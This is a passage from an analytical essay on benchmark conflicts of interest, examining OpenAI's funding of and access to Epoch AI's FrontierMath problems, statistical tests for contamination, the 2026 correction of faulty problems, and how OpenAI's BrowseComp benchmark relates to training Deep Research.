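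At that presentation OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. On the same day, Epoch AI posted a fifth version of the paper with a footnote thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch did not disclose in the footnote that OpenAI had commissioned the problems, owned them, and had most of the answers.

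On 18 January 2025, an Epoch AI contractor using the name Meemi complained on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety, that Epoch AI had kept OpenAI's funding from the public and from the contributing mathematicians. A user called bruce summarised the affair on the Effective Altruism Forum as it developed. According to this summary, Meemi alleged that Epoch AI had not told the mathematicians about the funding even after 20 December, when it was no longer bound to secrecy. Meemi had also heard second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and answers and used them for validation, which means checking versions of a model during development.

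In the same thread, Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director and co-founder, confirmed the funding and admitted that Epoch AI had made a mistake. Besiroglu also disclosed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. Meemi was therefore right about the access, but OpenAI staff soon denied the claim about validation.

The press covered the story within days. Meyer (2025), in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported on 21 January that OpenAI had not yet responded when asked whether it had used its access in training o3. The headline quotes Gary Marcus, who directed the words at OpenAI's presentation of o3 rather than at Epoch AI.

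On 23 January, Epoch AI published a clarification of who owned the problems and who could see them. This was about eleven weeks after the first paper and almost five weeks after OpenAI announced o3's score.

### What the agreement allowed

After a pilot funded by the investor Nat Friedman, OpenAI commissioned the 300 advanced problems that form the core of the benchmark. It owns all 300 and has all the statements and solutions, except the solutions to a held-out set of 50 problems. Epoch AI was still finalising that set when it published the clarification, so the set was unfinished when OpenAI announced o3's score in December.

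Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it may not share the questions or answers with anyone else unless OpenAI agrees in writing. The freedom to publish is important because a sponsor with a veto could hide its own bad results or a rival's good ones. The restriction on sharing favors OpenAI, because it keeps rival developers from getting the material OpenAI has.

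OpenAI had also agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Besiroglu disclosed this on LessWrong, and Epoch AI's clarification a few days later did not mention it. Outsiders can't look up the exact wording of a verbal promise, and it would be hard to enforce. A written promise would have been riskier for OpenAI to break, in case a whistleblower came forward. Even then, nobody outside OpenAI could easily check what goes into its training data, and a company can train on something without noticing.

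The promise was not in a written contract, so OpenAI's main reason to keep it was concern for its reputation. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said that Epoch AI could not vouch for o3's score until it had tested the model itself, but that he personally believed the score was genuine and saw no incentive for OpenAI to lie about it. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer argued that this was naive. He wrote that a scientist caught lying about a result loses their career, but a technology company competing for a whole market needs people to believe a false claim only until its lead is unbeatable, because its customers then have nowhere else to go.

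Romer's argument depends on one company taking the whole market, which has not happened. Customers who stop trusting OpenAI can switch to Google or Anthropic, so OpenAI has a reputation to lose. Still, Romer gives a decent reason to put a promise like this in writing.

The promise, as Besiroglu described it, covered only training. Nat McAleese of OpenAI went further on X. In the posts that bruce quotes, McAleese said OpenAI had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor o1 "at all", and had not trained on data derived from, inspired by or aimed at FrontierMath. McAleese also said that OpenAI's staff had downloaded the problems long after freezing the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after picking the version to announce.

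If accurate, these statements rule out tuning o3 to the benchmark as well as training on it. They are more credible than a general assurance because they are specific enough for a colleague who knew otherwise to contradict. But they come from an employee of the company that stood to gain, and outsiders can't verify them. They also cover only two models, and OpenAI kept the problems afterwards.

### Where Epoch AI's statements differ

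Epoch AI's staff gave several accounts of the arrangement within about five weeks, and some details changed.

| Subject | Earlier statement | Clarification of 23 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What Epoch AI could tell contributors | The contract kept it from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the data (Besiroglu, January) | The agreement did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor |
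| Who paid for the held-out set | It had independent funding (Besiroglu on X, 20 December, as others reported it) | OpenAI commissioned these problems and will own them |
| Whether the held-out set existed | OpenAI had not seen it, which implied that it did (Besiroglu, January) | Epoch AI was still finalising it |

The statements about contributors are compatible if the contract kept OpenAI's name secret but not the fact that an AI company was paying. This would also fit Besiroglu's remark that Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was funding the work, without naming the lab. Epoch AI would then be more at fault than the first apology implied, because it could have told every contributor that an AI company was funding the project. It's less clear whether it could also have told them that the sponsor would receive their solutions, though Besiroglu's reply suggests that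 it could not.

The statements about who paid for the held-out set are harder to reconcile. The plan may have changed between December and January, or Besiroglu may have meant a different set of problems. Epoch AI did not explain the difference in its clarification.

On 19 January, as bruce notes, Glazer corrected the impression that the held-out set already existed, saying that Epoch AI was still developing it. The correction mattered because the set was the best reassurance Epoch AI could offer, and in January Epoch AI could not yet use it to check whether o3's score was sound.

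### Readers, contributors and rivals

The FrontierMath affair wronged readers, contributors and rival developers in different ways, and fixing one wrong would not have fixed the others.

Readers of the paper first learned of a link to OpenAI after about six weeks, and learned who owned the problems and who could see them after about eleven. The delay mattered because people put more trust in a high score when the test seems independent of the company reporting it. OpenAI bears much of the responsibility, because Epoch AI had asked for permission to disclose the link before the November announcement. But Epoch AI had signed an agreement requiring that permission, and once it had permission, it announced the partnership without explaining the ownership or access. If it had published the full terms with the first paper, readers would have had little to complain about.

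According to The Decoder's account of the LessWrong post, contributors had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. Some people who are worried about AI are willing to help measure it but don't want to help build it. Meemi argued that contributors should have known, before deciding whether to take part, that their work might be used to make AI models more powerful.

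The most concrete complaint came through Carina Hong, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, who wrote on X that six mathematicians on the project had told her they hadn't known about OpenAI's privileged access and would have reconsidered taking part (Shapiro, 2025, *Epoch AI Faces Criticism Over OpenAI Funding Transparency for FrontierMath*). This is second-hand evidence about at most a tenth of the contributors, and people with a grievance were probably more likely to talk to her. However, Epoch AI itself acknowledged the main point, that many contributors were unaware of the details.

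At least one contributor, the mathematician Lionel Levine, guessed that OpenAI was the sponsor before this was disclosed. Levine, who wrote problems for the benchmark, said it had been clear from the start, though unstated, that the project had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was the obvious candidate. The sponsor's identity mattered enough that Levine drafted an email withdrawing from the project, but Levine never sent it and later thought that staying had been the right decision.

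In the apology, Besiroglu wrote that Epoch AI should have made openness with contributors "a non-negotiable part of our agreement with OpenAI". In the clarification, Epoch AI said it was contacting the mathematicians individually, and promised that future contributors could see the funding and data access terms before they took part. This promise came too late for the people who had already written problems, because OpenAI owned their work.

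OpenAI could run the FrontierMath problems itself whenever it liked, while Google or Anthropic could learn how its models did when Epoch AI tested them. Rival developers would have had a complaint about this even if Epoch AI had disclosed everything at the start.

The LessWrong article *some lessons from the openai frontiermath debacle* explains how access to the problems and solutions could help OpenAI even without training on the answers. It says OpenAI probably did not train on the problems, but might have used them to check a process reward model, an AI model that scores each step of another model's reasoning. Such a model is hard to get right for difficult problems, and a set of hard problems with full solutions would be very useful for testing it. A commenter argued more simply that machine learning research consists largely of trying many changes and keeping the ones that work, and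 that a company makes faster progress if it can use a hard test to identify them.

Another commenter doubted that the access was worth much, because OpenAI could set aside some of its own training problems for testing or hire mathematicians to write new ones, which would have taken only a little longer. The author replied that problems set aside from training would be less effective, but agreed that hiring mathematicians would not have taken much longer if they were just as willing to work for OpenAI directly. Some might not have been willing, going by what Hong reported.

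OpenAI's access to FrontierMath probably matters more for the fairness of public comparisons with its rivals than for the speed of its research. OpenAI can afford to commission its own hard mathematics problems, so its research in general probably doesn't depend much on the access. But those problems would not show its engineers which FrontierMath problems a model gets wrong, and the public uses FrontierMath to compare OpenAI with its rivals.

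Romer compares OpenAI to a rich pupil called Sam who gets all the possible exam questions in advance and arranges for help with the answers. Romer thinks the held-out set barely helps, because OpenAI would still see the 50 problem statements and could pay other mathematicians to solve them.

However, paying people to solve the problems whose solutions Epoch AI had withheld would be deliberate cheating, and OpenAI would have to trust those people to keep quiet. That is a much bigger step than misusing solutions the company already has. Withholding only the solutions therefore protects fairly well against carelessness and mild temptation, but poorly against a company determined to cheat.

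Romer also expected that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI independently assess o3. Epoch AI has since tested later OpenAI models and published their results on the held-out problems separately, so Romer was too pessimistic about how the arrangement would work.

### How the terms have changed

The finished base set, Tiers 1–3, is dated 28 February 2025, about ten weeks after the o3 announcement. Epoch AI made 10 of its 300 problems public and kept the other 290 private. Epoch AI had also disclosed in the clarification that OpenAI was commissioning an expansion with even harder problems. This became Tier 4, dated 1 July 2025, with 2 public and 48 private problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

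Scientific American reported that mathematicians working on Tier 4 had to sign a nondisclosure agreement requiring them to communicate only through the messaging app Signal, because an AI model might scan ordinary email and learn the problems from it. OpenAI nevertheless received more than half of the private problems directly. Its role was public by this time, so contributors were much more likely to know what they were agreeing to.

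Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026) gives the terms for both parts of the benchmark.

| Part of the benchmark | Private problems | Statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has | Solutions Epoch AI holds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 53 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 20 |
| Total | 338 | 318 | 265 | 73 |

OpenAI therefore had about 94% of the private statements and 78% of the private solutions. The held-out part of Tiers 1–3 is slightly larger than the 50 problems Epoch AI had announced.

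The protection is better in Tier 4, where Epoch AI withholds both the statements and the solutions of 20 problems, as it explained in *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Romer's objection doesn't apply to those 20, since OpenAI can't pay anyone to solve problems it has never seen. But 20 problems make a very small test, and each correct answer adds five percentage points to the score.

These counts describe FrontierMath before June 2026, when Epoch AI removed 12 faulty problems. Epoch AI now states alongside the benchmark's results that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to "a subset of the benchmark", and refers readers to a conflict of interest statement. Someone looking up a score can now see the conflict immediately, a big improvement on the footnote of December 2024. But "a subset" is still a rather mild description, because many readers would picture a small part, and before the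 June revision OpenAI had every private statement in Tiers 1–3.

Epoch AI chose different terms for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a separate benchmark of unsolved problems that it launched in July 2026. It developed the benchmark independently and is the sole owner. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, any company can buy access to the verifiers, the programs that check whether a proposed solution is correct. OpenAI was the only buyer at launch, so it still had access that its rivals lacked, though this time they could have bought it too.

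Privileged access is also less of a worry when nobody knows the answers. A developer with a verifier could let its model keep trying until the verifier accepted a solution. Rivals might reasonably complain about the head start, but the solution would still be new mathematics.

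## Whether access raised OpenAI's FrontierMath scores

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. When Epoch AI tested the released version the following April, the model solved about 10%. The gap was larger for the smaller o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch AI's. The gaps looked suspicious to critics, who already knew that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions.

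Differences in how OpenAI and Epoch AI ran the test probably explain most of the gaps between their scores. Epoch AI has also compared how later OpenAI models score on problems OpenAI has solutions to and on problems it doesn't. The comparisons give no clear sign that access to the solutions helped, but they are too small to rule out a moderate benefit. No such comparison exists for o3's original score.

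### Why OpenAI and Epoch AI got different scores

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. OpenAI used an early set of 180 problems, and Epoch AI used a later set of 290. With samples of that size, the standard error is about 3.7 points for o3's 15-point gap and about 3.9 points for o3-mini's 21-point gap.

Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's tests, so it could only suggest reasons for the difference. OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, given its models more computing power for each problem, or benefited from the different selection of problems. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, also pointed out that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of the model.

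The selection of problems can explain only part of the gap. A 25% score on 180 problems means o3 solved 45. If nearly all of those 180 stayed in the larger set, o3 would still have scored 45/290, or about 16%, even if it solved none of the roughly 110 new problems. The same calculation gives o3-mini 58/290, or 20%. Epoch AI's results for both models were well below these figures.

Computing power is a more likely explanation. A model that gets several attempts at each problem will usually solve more of them. GPT-5 Pro, for example, solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but not the same six, so it solved eight in total. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that, in 2025, GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once in 32 runs, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent solved 49% at least once in 16.

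Epoch AI's limit on the length of each attempt may also have lowered o3's score. Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly reaching it. The limit is now 1,000,000 tokens, so o3 would have had about 100,000 in April 2025. OpenAI could let o3 work for longer in its own tests.

The scaffold could also make a large difference. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an early 2025 essay, reports that o3-mini scored 20% with eight tries at each problem but 32% when it could use Python. Epoch AI's scaffold also lets models run Python, so that tool alone doesn't explain the difference between 32% and 11%. But scaffolds differ in many other ways. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another that kept the model's earlier reasoning available between steps. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well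 a model copes with unfamiliar interactive environments, so the size of that effect doesn't carry over to mathematics. Still, the result shows that two scores for the same model can differ by 37 points without any cheating.

Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the December version of o3, so it's hard to tell how much the change of model contributed to the difference in scores. The released o3 did slightly worse than o3-mini in Epoch AI's test, which is odd if it was the same model that set the record in December. The released model may have been weaker, or a length limit may have hurt o3 more than o3-mini.

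The last possible explanation for the gap is that OpenAI used the problems. If it had trained o3 on the solutions, the released model should also have done well in Epoch AI's test, which consisted mostly of problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Contamination normally affects a model's score no matter who runs the test, so it could explain the gap only if OpenAI had trained the December version on the solutions and then released a version without that training.

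Tuning the scaffold to the problems is a more plausible way for access to widen the gap, because it would raise the score in OpenAI's tests but not in Epoch AI's, which use a different scaffold. OpenAI's Nat McAleese denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide o3's development, and the two published scores aren't enough to tell whether he is right.

### How a held-out comparison works

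Suppose a model could solve 40% of the problems in each of two groups without seeing any solutions: those whose solutions its developer has, and those held out. If seeing the developer's solutions raises its score on the first group to 55%, its score on the held-out group stays at 40%, and the 15-point gap shows how much access helped.

The held-out problems might just be harder, however, so the comparison needs a rival's results as well. If *A* is a model's score on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and *H* is its score on the held-out ones, the estimated benefit is

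(*A* − *H*) for OpenAI's model, minus (*A* − *H*) for the rival's model.

A single model's gap can mislead in either direction. If the held-out problems are easier, a real benefit from access may be hidden.

FrontierMath's held-out groups are the 53 problems in Tiers 1–3 and the 20 in Tier 4 whose solutions OpenAI does not have. All the comparisons below predate the benchmark's correction in June 2026.

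### What Epoch AI found

In October 2025, Epoch AI published its first breakdown of solved problems by whether OpenAI had access to them. GPT-5 Pro had solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, including five that were held out. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 10 of the 20 held-out problems and 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had. Epoch AI later published the same breakdown for GPT-5.4 Pro and included Tiers 1–3.

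| Model | Part of the benchmark | Solved, OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, held out | Gap | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | −14 points | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −32 points | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | −30 points | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | +10 points | about 0.2 |

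Contamination would produce a positive gap. The *p*-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if access made no difference and the two groups were equally hard.

The usual formulas are unreliable for samples as small as those in Tier 4, but Fisher's exact test avoids the problem by counting combinations. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems. If the solved problems were a random 15 of the 48, the chance that exactly 5 of them came from OpenAI's 28 would be

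C(28, 5) × C(20, 10) / C(48, 15) ≈ 0.017,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Adding the probabilities of all the other splits that are no more likely than this one gives about 0.027.

Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro showed no evidence of overfitting, meaning that it had not become better at the problems OpenAI had than at similar ones. That is correct, since the model scored higher on the 20 problems held out from OpenAI, but it doesn't explain the gap. A gap this large is unlikely to be pure chance, and access to the solutions shouldn't make a model worse, so the held-out problems are probably easier, at least for this kind of model.

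This makes the higher scores on the held-out problems less reassuring. If a model would have scored 40 points higher on those problems than on the others without OpenAI's access, a gap of 30 points would mean that access had raised its score on the others by 10 points. Finding the same pattern in three models doesn't settle whether access helped, because all three come from one company and were tested on the same 48 problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that earlier models had solved, so its results overlap heavily with theirs.

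Rival models' results could show whether the held-out problems are easier than the rest. Epoch AI tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and other rival models on the same 48 problems, so it should have the data. But its announcements of these three results gave separate scores for the held-out problems and the rest only for OpenAI's models.

The comparison in Tiers 1–3 uses more problems and points towards contamination, though weakly. The standard error of the 10-point gap is

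√(0.52 × 0.48 / 237 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 53) ≈ 0.075,

or 7.5 points. The 95% confidence interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 7.5, which runs from about −5 to +25 points. The data are therefore compatible with no benefit at all, and also with a benefit large enough to change how readers should see the score. If access caused the whole gap, GPT-5.4 Pro's overall score of 50% was about 8 points too high.

About four fifths of the variance comes from the small held-out group. The comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of about 21 points. Holding out more problems would help, but even if Epoch AI had split the 290 problems into two groups of 145, the standard error would have been 5.8 points, and a 10-point gap would still not have been significant.

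GPT-5.4 Pro's gap was +10 points in Tiers 1–3 and −30 in Tier 4, a difference of 40 points with a standard error of about 16. Access could hardly have raised scores in one part and lowered them in the other, so the groups probably weren't equally hard in at least one part. It's impossible to tell which part without a rival's results.

### Benefits the comparison would miss

The held-out comparison detects memorised solutions well but more general benefits of access poorly. OpenAI has every private problem statement in Tiers 1–3, so its staff could train a model on other material covering the same topics. The model would then also improve on the held-out problems, and the comparison would show no gap.

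Knowing the style of the problems may be nearly as useful as knowing the topics. FrontierMath checks only the final answer, so a model can earn full credit without a proof. Jay Pantone, who works in combinatorics, found that OpenAI's models had reached correct answers to two of his problems through numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. A developer with hundreds of problem statements could learn how often such shortcuts work and train its models to look for them. Rivals can study the 12 public problems, but they can learn much less from them.

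There was an early hint that FrontierMath tests a fairly specific set of skills. Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer had expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad because it scored 25% on FrontierMath. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that o3-mini scored even higher on FrontierMath with Python but was nowhere near gold-medal level. However, the Olympiad requires proofs, and a model that is good at finding numerical answers may be bad at writing proofs even if its developer never looked at FrontierMath.

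Testing itself can weaken a held-out set, because the problem statements pass through OpenAI's servers. This happens whether Epoch AI uses OpenAI's programming interface, as it normally does, or the ChatGPT website, where it ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand after technical trouble with its usual method. Epoch AI is aware of this kind of risk, since it tested a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek through another company for data security.

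When Epoch AI tests OpenAI's models, the company receives the problem statements but not the solutions, and it would have to retrieve the statements from its records deliberately. Other developers also receive the statements when Epoch AI tests models hosted on their servers. But "held out" is a little too strong for problems that Epoch AI has sent to OpenAI several times.

A model may also solve a held-out problem with help from published mathematics, since a private problem isn't always new. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Epoch AI allows models to look up papers, and a rival's model could have found the same one, so OpenAI's access didn't provide this advantage.

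### The correction of June 2026

All of these comparisons used a benchmark with many faulty problems. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. A month later, it released a corrected version and put the share of problems with errors at 42%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 (43%). Epoch AI corrected 123 of them and removed 5. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, or 38% in total.

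According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then started an independent audit, using GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, which mathematicians then reviewed.

Giving a developer access can help correct a benchmark, because the developer can compare its model's work with the official solution and notice mistakes. It could also bias the corrections. If OpenAI had reported only the problems its own models seemed to get wrong, the corrections would have tended to raise its models' scores more than others'. An audit that used a rival's model and human reviewers reduces this concern.

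Errors in benchmark problems can make a model look less capable than it is. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a mistake in the statement of one of its public sample problems. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written, but their answer didn't match the official one. If a problem in the private set had a similar mistake, a model that answered it correctly would be marked wrong.

Scores rose after the correction, but the ranking of models stayed much the same. GPT-5 Pro went from 13% on the old Tier 4 to 19.5% on the new one. Part of the rise comes from removing problems that no model could be expected to get right. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that models of the time could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath even with many attempts. If about a third of the problems had fatal errors, those errors may explain that limit as much as the difficulty of the mathematics does.

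The errors also made the held-out comparisons less sensitive. If a third of the problems in each group were impossible to answer correctly, a benefit of 15 points on the sound problems would have looked like 10 points on the whole group. If the faulty problems were unevenly distributed between the groups, they could have created a gap or hidden one. The GPT-5.4 Pro comparison appears to be the latest that Epoch AI has published, so there is no held-out comparison for the corrected set.

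The old errors might still be useful for detecting contamination, because a model will rarely give a wrong official answer unless it has memorised it. At the overall error rate, roughly 100 of the 237 Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had would have contained an error of some kind. Epoch AI could check its old results and count how often each model gave an official answer that later turned out to be wrong. If OpenAI's models did so much more often than equally capable rivals, that would be strong evidence that they had learned from the solutions, even if the two groups of problems weren't equally hard.

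### How rival models compare

Rivals without access to the problems have mostly kept up with OpenAI, which suggests that access did not give it a large advantage. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro led Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on Tier 4 by one problem. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then set a record of 19%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, before GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in January 2026.

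Gemini 3 Pro's score may have been too low. Technical errors kept it from completing 3 of the 48 problems despite repeated attempts, and Epoch AI counted those as wrong. If it had solved all three, it would have scored 25%.

According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Google DeepMind reported in May 2026 that its AI Co-mathematician, a system built around Gemini, scored 48% on the old Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%. The scores aren't directly comparable, because Google's system is a research workbench rather than a single model in Epoch AI's scaffold. But Google's result suggests that a company can score this high without OpenAI's access if it builds a good enough system.

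On the corrected Tier 4, which has 41 private problems, the leading models have now almost run out of problems to fail. These were the best scores by developer in Epoch AI's data as of mid-October 2026:

| Developer | Model | Score on the corrected Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 78.0% |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 | 46.3% |
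| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | 46.3% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 39.0% |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 31.7% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | 26.8% |

OpenAI is still first, but its lead over Anthropic is about two problems, too few to show that its model is better. Google is further behind, and the other developers are far behind. Anthropic reached 95% without OpenAI's privileges, so a very high score doesn't require them, though they might have helped OpenAI get there sooner.

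The large gaps between OpenAI's figures and Epoch AI's have also disappeared, at least for this model generation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a Tier 4 score of 97.6% for the model, which matches Epoch AI's data, though OpenAI may have quoted Epoch AI's result. OpenAI's comparison table lists Claude Fable 5 at 87.8%, while 量子位 reports 90.2%, a difference of one problem out of 41.

High scores limit how much memorised solutions can explain. Epoch AI removed seven private problems from Tier 4 in June. Even if all seven were held out, at least 13 held-out problems remain. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem in the private set, so it solved at least 12 of those 13, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved them all. Unless OpenAI has since obtained the solutions, its models can solve problems of this kind without having seen the answers.

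*GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained*, an article by the software vendor MindStudio, reports that Astra scored 83% on Tier 4 even without writing out any reasoning. That score is 34 of the 41 problems, and OpenAI had the solutions to at most 28. If the figure is right, Astra solved at least six held-out problems without written reasoning. Answering without working is what one would expect from memorisation, but memorising OpenAI's copy of the solutions can't fully explain the score.

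These results are reassuring about the latest models but are little evidence about earlier ones. Access to the answers can't raise the score of a model that already solves every problem, but it could have greatly raised the score of o3, which was 10 to 25%. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. By September 2026, AI models had between them solved every problem in the tier at least once, and Epoch AI described it as saturated. Tier 4 therefore can't show much about future models either, because a score near 100% on both groups of problems leaves no room for a gap.

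OpenAI's models also do well on mathematics tests that OpenAI didn't pay for, which makes access a less obvious explanation for their FrontierMath scores. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record on an index that combines many mathematics benchmarks. It also found in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude models tended to be weaker at mathematics than their general ability would suggest. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic on FrontierMath therefore fits a wider pattern, though the evidence is less independent if FrontierMath counts towards the index.

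Testing models on unsolved problems avoids the question of leaked solutions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested five AI models on 68 conjectures that were open as of August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks proofs, so a memorised answer or a numerical shortcut would not earn credit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. This is consistent with OpenAI having the strongest model for mathematics at the time, but a lead of two problems is very weak evidence.

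## BrowseComp and Deep Research: testing a product on the kind of task it was trained for

OpenAI wrote BrowseComp itself, whereas it had paid another organisation to build FrontierMath. Its BrowseComp team had also worked on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report with citations. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that Deep Research had solved about half of BrowseComp, while none of the other models in the comparison reached 10%. All the models were OpenAI's own, and it had trained Deep Research on tasks similar to those in BrowseComp.

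### Questions written backwards

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, each with one short answer. The human trainers who wrote them started from a fact and worked backwards, combining details until the fact was hard to find but easy to check.

To take an invented example, a trainer who knows about a minor composer might ask which composer grew up in a port town, worked as a postal clerk, wrote exactly three string quartets and had a sister who founded a school. Confirming the right name from a biography takes a few minutes, but finding it may mean going through hundreds of composers.

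But the trainer can't easily rule out a second composer who fits. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* reports that OpenAI dropped about 21 questions because their official answers were ambiguous or wrong. Trainers also attempted 1,255 of the questions and answered 29.2% within two hours. The official answer matched 86.4% of theirs. The other 50 or so could be human mistakes or second valid answers.

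Nearly all of BrowseComp's difficulty is in the searching. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 of its questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% correctly when given the relevant documents, but only 14.6% when it had to find them with a basic keyword search. BrowseComp scores are therefore weak evidence of whether Deep Research writes good reports, which is what its users mostly want. OpenAI acknowledged this kind of limit by comparing BrowseComp to programming competitions, which are a useful but incomplete test of coding ability (reported in InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research Skills*).

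### The launch comparison

Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a leaderboard that collects published scores, lists the results from OpenAI's launch:

| Model | Web access | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | Yes | 51.5% |
| o1 | No | 9.9% |
| GPT-4o with browsing | Yes | 1.9% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.6% |

Only one of the four other entries, GPT-4o with browsing, could search the web, and it scored barely one point higher than GPT-4o without browsing. This shows that giving an ordinary model a browser isn't enough to score well on BrowseComp. The comparison doesn't show whether Deep Research was better than competing products from Google, Perplexity or xAI, because InfoQ and Weights & Biases both describe results for OpenAI models only.

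OpenAI did report that its own product, Deep Research, was often highly confident in wrong answers, which is a serious fault in a research tool.

OpenAI launched Deep Research on 2 February 2025 (*Introducing deep research*, 2025) and extended it to all Plus subscribers on 25 February. BrowseComp came out on 10 April, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI introduces BrowseComp, a benchmark for AI internet browsing* (2025). That was 67 days after the launch, so the benchmark couldn't have helped to sell Deep Research at first. The launch announcement relied on tests written by others and on OpenAI's internal evaluations.

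All ten of BrowseComp's authors are also credited on Deep Research, and two of them, Isa Fulford and Zhiqing Sun, were its research leads. The trainers used an early version of Deep Research to check that their questions were hard enough, so work on the product and the test probably overlapped.

### What OpenAI trained Deep Research on

The main criticism of the comparison is that OpenAI trained Deep Research for this kind of test. How much this undermines the comparison depends on whether OpenAI trained the model on BrowseComp's own questions, on other questions in the same format, or on web research in general.

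If OpenAI had trained Deep Research on the BrowseComp questions themselves, the score would be nearly worthless. There is no direct evidence that it did, and the results make it unlikely, though it may have had the opportunity if some of the questions existed while it was still developing the product. Weights & Biases reports that Deep Research failed some of the questions in all 64 attempts, which would be odd for a model that had learned the answers. Such a model would probably also have scored well above 51.5%.

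The evidence for training on the format is much stronger. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) says that the company created new browsing datasets and used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards its successes. Some tasks were open-ended and came with rubrics, while others had definite answers that a grader could check automatically. One aim was to teach the model to find specific information across many websites. According to Steel.dev, OpenAI also noted that it had trained the model for BrowseComp-style tasks, so critics are citing the company's own disclosure.

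Training on this format could teach a model habits that help on BrowseComp but are less useful elsewhere. Every BrowseComp question has an answer, so a model never scores by concluding that the information doesn't exist. A wrong answer scores the same as a blank one, so a model does best by always guessing. But a customer who asks whether any supplier meets a list of requirements needs to know if none does, or if the answer is uncertain.

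But this training probably teaches mostly real skill at searching. On GAIA, a test of real-world questions that OpenAI didn't write, Deep Research averaged 67.4%, against 63.6% for the previous leader. That result is much better evidence of skill than its 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, where OpenAI gave Deep Research a browser and Python but compared it with models that apparently had neither. However, GAIA's answers had leaked widely online, and OpenAI said it had blocked several websites to keep the model from finding them.

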